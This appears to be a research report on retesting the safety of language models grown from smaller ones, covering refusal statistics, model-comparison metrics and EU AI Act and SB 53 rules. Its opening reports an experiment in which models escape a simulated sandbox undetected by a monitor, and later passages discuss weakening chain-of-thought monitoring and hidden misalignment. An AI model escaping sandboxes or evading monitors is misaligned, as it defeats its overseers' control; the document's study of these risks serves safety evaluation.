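Another AISI experiment used a monitor with access only to a model's actions. The researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

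The 45% leaves out runs in which the model refused, which were 64% of the total. If the model made an attempt in all the others, the share of all runs that ended in an undetected escape was

$$0.36 \times 0.45 \approx 0.16.$$

If the refused attempts would have succeeded as often as the others, training that removed those refusals could raise undetected escapes from 16% of runs to as much as 45%, even if neither the monitor nor the model's skill at evading it changed. A developer who retests only the monitor after growth would miss this increase.

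Nobody has said publicly whether these models were grown from smaller ones, so the evidence is indirect. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that models reason better without written steps when the base model has a lower perplexity, and that some architecture changes help too. Growth changes the architecture, and developers use it to lower perplexity, so there is reason to expect the same problem in grown models. Added layers might matter especially, because they give the model more steps of computation before it writes the next word, though that is a guess. Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can make a model better at controlling its chain of thought. Both are common in post-training, so a monitor that works on a grown base model may do worse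 on the finished model.

OpenAI has already seen the effect in a released model, GPT-6 Astra. According to The Stack, the model's system card describes shorter chains of thought that often omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. Monitoring can also be weaker than public evidence suggests. Jurkovic and colleagues came to think this of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples that the company had left out of its public report.

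### Measuring how far a model has moved

A developer could decide how much to retest by measuring how much the model has changed. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) developed several ways to do this for the European Commission's research centre. They wanted to determine when EU law should treat a modified model as a new one, but the measures don't depend on the law.

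They prefer to compare *capability profiles*. A profile gives a model's level in each of four broad cognitive domains, which evaluators estimate from its success on tasks of known difficulty. The distance between the original profile $C_o$ and the altered one $C_a$ is the sum of the changes:

$$d(C_o, C_a) = \sum_i |C_{o,i} - C_{a,i}|.$$

If a model's ability levels change from (3, 2, 4, 3) to (4, 2, 5, 3), the distance is 2. Distances add up over successive changes as long as no ability rises in one change and falls in another. A developer could therefore divide the total distance among growth, further training and post-training, unless post-training lowered an ability that the earlier stages had raised.

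This measure has a serious gap for safety, because a model that lost all its refusals but kept its abilities would have a distance of zero from its earlier version. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that tendencies can change while capabilities stay the same, and suggest adding a profile of tendencies in future work.

Their second approach compares the two models' answers question by question. It uses a measure by Goel and colleagues called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement:

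$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the two models pick the same option if each picks at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over a set $D$ of multiple-choice questions:

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{o \in O(x)} p_1(o)\,p_2(o),$$

where $O(x)$ holds the options for question $x$. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach:

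$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}.$$

Here $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The first term covers agreement on right answers, and the second covers agreement on the same wrong answer.

If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and are always certain of their choice, their expected agreement is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 \times \tfrac13 \approx 0.653$. If they give the same answer to 90% of the questions, CAPA is 0.71. If they agree on only 70%, CAPA is 0.13, barely above the score for unrelated models, although both are still 80% accurate.

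CAPA is easy to misread right after function-preserving growth, because a perfect copy does not necessarily score 1. Suppose a source model gives the correct option a probability of 0.7 on every question and each of the three wrong options 0.1. Its agreement with an exact copy is $0.49 + 3 \times 0.01 = 0.52$. The agreement expected by chance is also 0.52, so CAPA is zero. The developer should therefore first compute the source model's CAPA with itself, then use that as the baseline for CAPA between the source and the grown model.

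Pacchiardi and colleagues want to detect broad changes, so they rank CAPA, which depends heavily on the choice of benchmark, below capability profiles. That dependence is useful for checking refusals, because a developer can use a set of only harmful requests to test whether a model still handles them the same way.

The easiest approach is to estimate the change from a proxy, such as the compute, money or data used for the modification, or the number of parameters it altered. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a proxy needs experimental support. They propose systematically varying one kind of modification across several models, measuring how much the models' capability profiles change, and setting a threshold only if the proxy predicts that change. Their list of modifications includes fine-tuning, distillation, pruning and quantisation (storing weights less precisely), but not growth. Nobody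 appears to have run the experiment for growth.

The usual proxies, parameter count and training compute, look like poor guides to whether a grown model needs new safety tests. Function-preserving growth can double a model's parameters without changing any of its answers. Training on the ten examples that removed a chat model's refusals took almost no compute. A regulator or developer who relied on either proxy would get at least one of these cases badly wrong.

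### How many prompts a comparison needs

Well-trained chat models comply with few plainly harmful requests, so comparisons before and after growth often involve small numbers. Suppose the source model answers 10 out of 1,000 harmful prompts and the grown model answers 20. The failure rate appears to have doubled from 1% to 2%. With separate random samples of prompts for each model, the standard error of the difference is

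$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.015 \times 0.985}{1000}} \approx 0.0054,$$

where 0.015 is the average of the two rates. The difference of 0.01 is 1.84 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.07. If the models were equally safe, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 7% of such tests.

By the usual cutoff of 5%, the difference is not significant. A developer could truthfully report "no significant change in refusals" after a test that gave fairly good reason to suspect one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true change from 1% to 2%, the developer would need

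$$n = \frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{2 \times 0.015 \times 0.985} + 0.84\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99 + 0.02 \times 0.98}\big)^2}{(0.02-0.01)^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

prompts for each model.

A perfect score leaves some doubt too. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 prompts is $(1-p)^{1000}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.003, so a model with a failure rate of about 0.3% could still get a perfect score. At that rate, a service that receives a million similar requests would give about 3,000 harmful answers.

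Giving both models the *same* prompts makes a comparison much more informative. McNemar's test ignores the prompts on which both models did well or both failed, and asks whether the rest divide more unevenly than coin tosses would. Here are two ways in which the source model could fail on 10 of 1,000 shared prompts and the grown model on 20:

| Pattern of failures | Only source fails | Only grown model fails | Both fail | p-value |
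|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grown model repeats every old failure | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.002 |
| No failure in common | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0.10 |

In the first case, all ten differences go the same way. If each were independently equally likely to go either way, this would happen with a probability of $2 \times (1/2)^{10} \approx 0.002$. This is strong evidence of a decline, even though the difference between the same overall rates was not significant before.

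Two models with *equal* refusal rates can also fail on different prompts. If each fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts with no overlap, both refuse 98%, and any test of the rates will find no difference. But the grown model answers 20 harmful requests that its source refused. If refusal is scored as the correct one of two options, CAPA is −0.02, so the models' failures are no more alike than those of unrelated models. If they had 15 failures in common, CAPA would be 0.74.

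Someone then has to read the 20 new failures to see whether they are scattered or all in one language or on one subject. Clustering is a particular worry with upcycled models because the experts they use vary with the kind of text. Models usually choose words partly at random, so a source model's answers will also vary from one run to the next. Running it twice shows how much variation to expect without any change in the weights.

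### A test sequence for a grown model

The sequence below follows from the evidence so far. It is not established practice, and no developer appears to have published results from all three stages.

**Right after growth**, the developer checks that a function-preserving operator has left the outputs unchanged. Comparing next-token scores is better than comparing finished answers, because a tiny rounding difference can change one word and then the rest of the answer. The check takes little compute, since 300 random prompts would have a 95% chance of catching a programming mistake that affected 1% of inputs. The sample should include long conversations and several languages, because a mistake might affect only certain kinds of input. If the outputs match, the old results still describe the model for now, except those that involved fine-tuning. If the operator was never meant to preserve the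 outputs, the developer should take a first set of measurements at this point, so that nobody later blames training for damage caused by growth.

**During further training**, the developer runs a small, fixed set of tests at regular intervals, starting once the loss has recovered. The prompts and settings stay the same each time to allow the paired comparison. For a grown chat model, the set should include both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. For a grown base model, tests of dangerous abilities matter more because there are few refusals to track. If the model can now do something that earlier tests found it could not, the developer brings the full tests forward.

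Repeated testing raises the risk of false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. A simple correction divides the cutoff by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025. Ten new failures with no old ones fixed would still be significant. The developer also has to keep the test prompts out of the training data, or the tests will gradually lose their value.

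**After new post-training**, the developer tests the finished model in full. This includes *elicitation*, which means working hard to bring out the model's best performance, for instance with tools, better prompts, many attempts and fine-tuning. It also includes adversarial testing, in which people and automated attackers try to get past the refusals. They should design new attacks for the grown model, because most old ones are requests that worked on the source model or that developers have since trained against. They should also try each attack repeatedly, because one that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts.

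Safeguards need to be tested together with the finished model, including in cases where the model has information that a monitor is present. The old results are still useful for deciding which weaknesses to check first, and as a baseline for every prompt given to both models.

These final tests should come before the developer's own staff start relying on the model, which may be well before its public release. METR (2026) argued in a progress report that periodically assessing a whole company is much more promising for misalignment risk than assessing one model at release. Periodic assessment would also suit growth, since a company may grow a model and use it internally for some time without releasing anything.

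### What a good record can and cannot show

Developers sometimes cite the behaviour of earlier models as evidence about newer ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, for example, claims that experience with the company's previous models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in its newer ones. The argument is somewhat persuasive because the company trains its models in similar ways and would expect similar results. It might seem even stronger for a grown model, which starts from the weights of a model that behaved well.

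The main objection is that a model may have a clean record because it was unable to do harm. Suppose the earlier models could not have sabotaged safety research even if they had tried. They would have a clean record whether or not they had safe tendencies:

$$\frac{P(\text{clean record} \mid \text{safe tendencies})}{P(\text{clean record} \mid \text{unsafe tendencies})} = \frac{1}{1}.$$

If the ratio is 1, a clean record is no evidence about the tendencies, and the new model might be the first able to act on bad ones. If even an incapable model would leave visible traces of misbehaviour, such as clumsy failed attempts, the ratio rises above 1 and a clean record becomes some evidence of safety. But the developer must be good at spotting these traces, and the results on monitoring suggest that this is getting harder.

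The sample of model generations is also small. Even if every generation carried the same independent risk of a serious failure, ten generations without one would be compatible with a risk of up to 26% per generation, by the same calculation that gave 0.3% for 1,000 prompts. The assumption of equal risk is generous, because each generation differs from the last in the ways that matter most. Anthropic acknowledges, as one limitation of its own assessment, that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

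Defenders of the argument can reply that nobody should expect proof, and that a track record is more informative when people make predictions and then check them. Researchers could develop a safety method using only an older model, fix every detail, and then test it on a much more capable one. A method that passed this test several times, over large jumps in ability, would deserve more trust than one that had only worked on the model it was built for. A developer can also say in advance which future models a result should cover. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment of two Claude models would also apply to future models within a specified scope. For models grown from smaller ones, such a scope could limit the increase in size, the amount of further training and the gain on ability tests.

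Growth also lets a developer work in small steps. The developer can start from a model that gives exactly the same outputs as the old one and stop to test it as often as necessary, whereas a model trained from scratch has no earlier version with a safety record. Small steps help only if the tests can detect the change that matters while it is still small.

Forecasts based on earlier models can be badly wrong. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* revisits a forecast about AI reasoning without written steps. Using models released up to April 2026, the forecasters had expected that by 2028 AI would handle tasks that take people seven minutes, and by the end of the decade, tasks that take 30 minutes. They now roughly estimate that GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, can handle tasks of 15 to 40 minutes. Anyone who built a safety case on the old trend would have expected written reasoning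 to remain necessary for years longer than it did.

The reply therefore justifies using an old record to decide what to test first and how large a change to expect, but not skipping the tests, especially when the record comes from a model that was too weak to fail in the way people now worry about.

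## What rules and company policies require

The law may require a developer to assess a grown model again, even if the source model has a good record. The European Union has detailed rules on when a company may rely on an earlier assessment. Its AI Act sets duties for the *provider* of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the market. If training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses *systemic risk*, a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. The provider must then evaluate the model and reduce the risk.

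Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out how a company should assess and control models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. ServiceNow has also signed, but the safety chapter is unlikely to apply to its grown models, because a 15-billion-parameter model would need about 110 trillion training tokens to reach $10^{25}$ operations. Shanghai AI Laboratory, Kuaishou and KT have also published grown models but are not on the list.

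Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the Act changed in 2026. The EU's GPAI Code of Practice dates from July 2025, before that change, but its structure seems to have survived, since the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) still used the original numbering in October 2026.

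### Relying on an earlier model

The code allows a company to compare a new model with a *safe reference model*, one whose risks the company has already accepted. The comparison covers one systemic risk at a time. Every signatory has to consider four such risks: loss of control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents.

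Appendix 2.1 sets three requirements for a safe reference model:

- It reached the market before the chapter came out, or it has passed a full risk assessment and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The company knows enough about its architecture, abilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

A source model released in early 2025 could therefore serve as a reference even if nobody assessed it under the code. A company that grows its own model automatically meets the knowledge requirement. If it grows somebody else's open-weight model, it automatically meets that requirement only if it has everything needed for a full assessment, which the downloaded weights alone may not provide.

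Under Appendix 2.2, the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three further conditions:

- The company has looked for risks and foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
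- There is no known difference between the models that could foreseeably increase the risk by a material amount, and no other reasonable ground to expect such an increase.

Two published versions of the appendix differ on what the last comparison covers. The version by Samwald and colleagues includes "relevant architectural details", while the one in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists only capabilities, propensities and safety mitigations. A company that has added layers or experts has to consider directly whether they increase the risk under the first wording, whereas under the second the architecture matters only if it gives reasonable grounds to expect more risk.

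A company whose model passes the comparison mainly avoids outside scrutiny. It does not have to bring in independent evaluators, give them free access to the model after release, or publish a summary of its report. If the model passes for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the six-monthly report updates that the code requires for its most capable models. It still has to do its own assessment of the model and justify the comparison to the AI Office. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

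### Why a grown model would usually fail

A model would easily meet these conditions right after function-preserving growth, because its scores match its source's. But hardly anyone would release a model at that point. Under the code's glossary, each side of a comparison is a single version of a model, so a pass before further training would not cover the version that training produces.

The benchmark condition becomes a problem when a grown model is trained further. KT's model is far too small for the safety chapter to apply, but if a signatory's grown model gained as much as KT's did, almost 35 points on school mathematics, the signatory could not call the gain minor. Most successful growth projects would therefore fail the comparison with their source model.

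Comparing models one risk at a time could help in some cases. *LLAMA PRO* more than doubled its score on a programming test, while its general knowledge score hardly changed. A much larger model with that pattern would probably fail the comparison for cyberattacks, but it might pass for manipulation if the tests relevant to manipulation showed no gain. Passing for a single risk is harder under the Future of Life Institute's wording, which requires tests of general capabilities as well as tests specific to the risk.

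The margin of error matters too. Suppose two equally capable models take ten independent tests, and chance decides which one scores higher each time. The probability that the new model comes out lower on all ten is

$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{10} \approx 0.001.$$

With no margin, even a model that had gained nothing would almost always fail, but a generous margin could hide a real gain. The code also calls for a safety margin for measurement errors, so companies should not dismiss a doubtful increase as noise.

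The reference model does not have to be the source model. A company could grow a small model into a medium-sized one and compare it with its more capable flagship, whose risks it has already accepted. The grown model might then easily pass the benchmark condition, even if it had improved greatly on its source. The comparison would depend mostly on the models' tendencies and safeguards, which light capability benchmarks don't measure. If growth and further training had weakened the grown model's refusals, it could be more dangerous than the flagship despite being less capable.

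Under the wording "no known differences", a company could benefit from not measuring refusals after growth, because it would then know of no decline. But this ignorance is a weak defence, because the condition also covers other reasonable grounds to expect more risk, such as the erosion of refusals under harmless fine-tuning.

### When companies have to assess a model again

Signatories commit to running lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points that each company must describe and justify in its own safety framework. The code suggests defining these points by time, training compute or stage of development, among other things. It does not mention growth, although growth would make a sensible trigger. A trigger based on compute alone would be inadequate, because stacking can change a model's behaviour before any further training.

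A company must complete a full assessment before it puts a model on the market. It must repeat the assessment if there are reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. One example in the code is a material change in the model's capabilities or tendencies, such as through further post-training. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the result. Growth followed by long training would nearly always count as such a change. The company may reuse any parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate.

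Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all accepted these triggers by signing the code. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI has outlined how its safety work fits the code. METR (2025) offers companies a template for a framework based on the code, including a section on similarly safe models. A company that adapts the template could add a sentence requiring new tests whenever it builds a model from earlier weights.

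The code may also give regulators information that the public lacks. A signatory has to tell the AI Office how it developed a model, including the training method, and how the model differs from others it has put on the market. It also has to outline the techniques it plans to use to develop the model over the next six months. If a company reports honestly, the AI Office should therefore learn that a model was grown from a smaller one, even if the company publishes nothing about it.

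The full assessment is tied to placing a model on the market, so a company's staff could use a grown model internally for months after only the lighter tests. If that internal use is essential to a product or service for others, however, the Commission treats the model as already on the market, and the full assessment applies.

### Growing another company's model

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes its provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicative threshold for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original model.

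For a dense language model, training compute is roughly

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D,$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. A model with 14 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens took

$$6 \times (14 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 1.26 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, so the line is at $4.2 \times 10^{23}$. Now suppose another company upcycles this model into a mixture of experts that uses 20 billion parameters on each token.

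| Tokens after upcycling | Operations | Share of original compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ | 10% |
| 3 trillion | $3.6 \times 10^{23}$ | 29% |
| 3.5 trillion | $4.2 \times 10^{23}$ | 33%, at the line |
| 5 trillion | $6.0 \times 10^{23}$ | 48% |

If the company had kept the dense model and trained it further, it would have reached the threshold after 5 trillion tokens. A grown model reaches it after fewer tokens because each token takes more computation.

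The guidelines give this formula only for dense models, with $P$ as the *total* number of parameters. Using the total for a mixture of experts would greatly overstate the compute. If the upcycled model stored 80 billion parameters, the company would seem to cross the threshold after training on just 875 billion tokens. The guidelines' general rule is to count the operations the model actually performs, which supports using only the active parameters.

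Estimates may be off by up to 30%, so a company that reports $3.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations could have used almost $4.7 \times 10^{23}$, which is over the threshold. If a company neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the original developer used, the threshold becomes a third of $10^{23}$ operations for a model without systemic risk. The upcycling company in the example would then cross it after about 280 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the usual amount.

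Crossing the threshold has modest consequences here. Even with the source model's compute included, the upcycled model is far below $10^{25}$ operations, so the company does not have to test it for systemic risks. The company does have to document its changes, follow a copyright policy for the new training data and publish a summary of that data. The European Commission says in its answers to common questions that these limits are meant to support innovation, and it expects the criterion to apply only in "exceptional circumstances".

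The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. A company that modifies such a model beyond the threshold must notify the Commission, evaluate the grown model and reduce its risks. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk.

### Growing your own model

The one-third criterion does not apply to the original developer. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run and includes any later development by the same provider. The law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission* (2025) that under the Commission's earlier working paper, a provider's own modifications could create a new model.

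The original developer must still keep the model's documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, assess that risk continuously. But the old and new versions may legally count as one model even when they differ greatly in size and ability.

It is unclear how far this applies to grown models, because the guidelines do not mention growth explicitly. LongCat-Flash's developers grew it so early that the main training stage afterwards looks like the large pretraining run, and the source model's training looks like a small preliminary step. A model grown after its own full pretraining, and then trained on several trillion more tokens, is harder to classify. It could count as a later version of the old model or as a new model with a second large run.

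Whether a grown model counts as a new model could affect its compliance deadline. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act, and this date applies throughout their lifecycle. Under a literal reading, a company that grew one of these models and released the result in late 2026 might still have until August 2027. A regulator could argue that a much larger model with trillions of tokens of new training is a new model. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

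### How growth can slip under a compute threshold

The simplest way to evade a compute threshold would be to train a small model, grow it and report only the compute used afterwards. The guidelines prevent this for the $10^{25}$ threshold. The compute used to produce a model's weights also counts towards the total for any new model built from them, including "through weight initialisation", which describes growth almost exactly.

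Three other gaps remain, and one comes from more efficient training. If the 20% reduction in training compute that *InfiX-V1* reports from adding layers held at a much larger scale, a model that would take $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train from scratch would take $0.96 \times 10^{25}$ when grown. It would be about as capable, but the presumption of systemic risk would no longer apply. Any improvement in training methods has this effect, so the problem is not specific to growth.

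The two EU thresholds can also fail to line up. Suppose a company takes another developer's model that was trained with $8 \times 10^{24}$ operations, grows it and uses $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ more. The total is

$$8 \times 10^{24} + 2.5 \times 10^{24} = 1.05 \times 10^{25},$$

which is enough for the presumption of systemic risk. But the added compute is only 31% of the original, so under the one-third criterion the company is not the provider. The original developer never made the larger model, and its own model is below the threshold. This can happen whenever the source model took between $7.5 \times 10^{24}$ and $10^{25}$ operations. The Commission could still treat the modifier as the provider, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the model changed significantly.

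Companies can also modify a model one after another. In the upcycling example, suppose the first company stops after 3 trillion tokens, below the threshold, and a second company then trains the grown model on 4 trillion more, using $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ operations. If the "original model" is now the upcycled one, with all its inherited compute, the threshold is a third of that total, or $5.4 \times 10^{23}$, and the second company is below it too. Neither company has then become a provider, although together they have used two thirds as much compute as the dense model's developer. If the original model is still the dense one, the second company has crossed the threshold. The guidelines' section on modifiers does not settle which reading is right.

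The rules treat transferring abilities through text differently from transferring them through weights. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of another model, the teacher. The compute used to train the teacher does not count toward the threshold, but the compute used to generate non-public training text does. A developer close to the threshold might therefore prefer distillation to growth, even if the two produced equally capable models.

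Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if it is below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It can also adjust the threshold as training becomes more efficient. But designation works only if somebody notices the model, and a lower threshold would also cover many models that pose little risk.

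In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter urged the Commission to explore thresholds based on factors other than compute, including capabilities. Their main worry was that the current threshold would cover too many models, since they expected it to cover hundreds within a few years. A capability test could help with both this problem and evasion, because it would catch an efficiently grown model and leave out a weak one that had used a lot of compute. Such a test could use the capability profiles of Pacchiardi and colleagues, though these would not detect that a model had stopped refusing harmful requests.

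### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The law does not mention growth, but the compute used to train a source model would most likely count toward the grown model's total.

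SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law sets no threshold like the EU's one-third figure, but large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must explain in a published framework how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough. A company that regularly grows its models could list growth in its framework as a kind of modification and state how much further training or gain in ability would require a new report.
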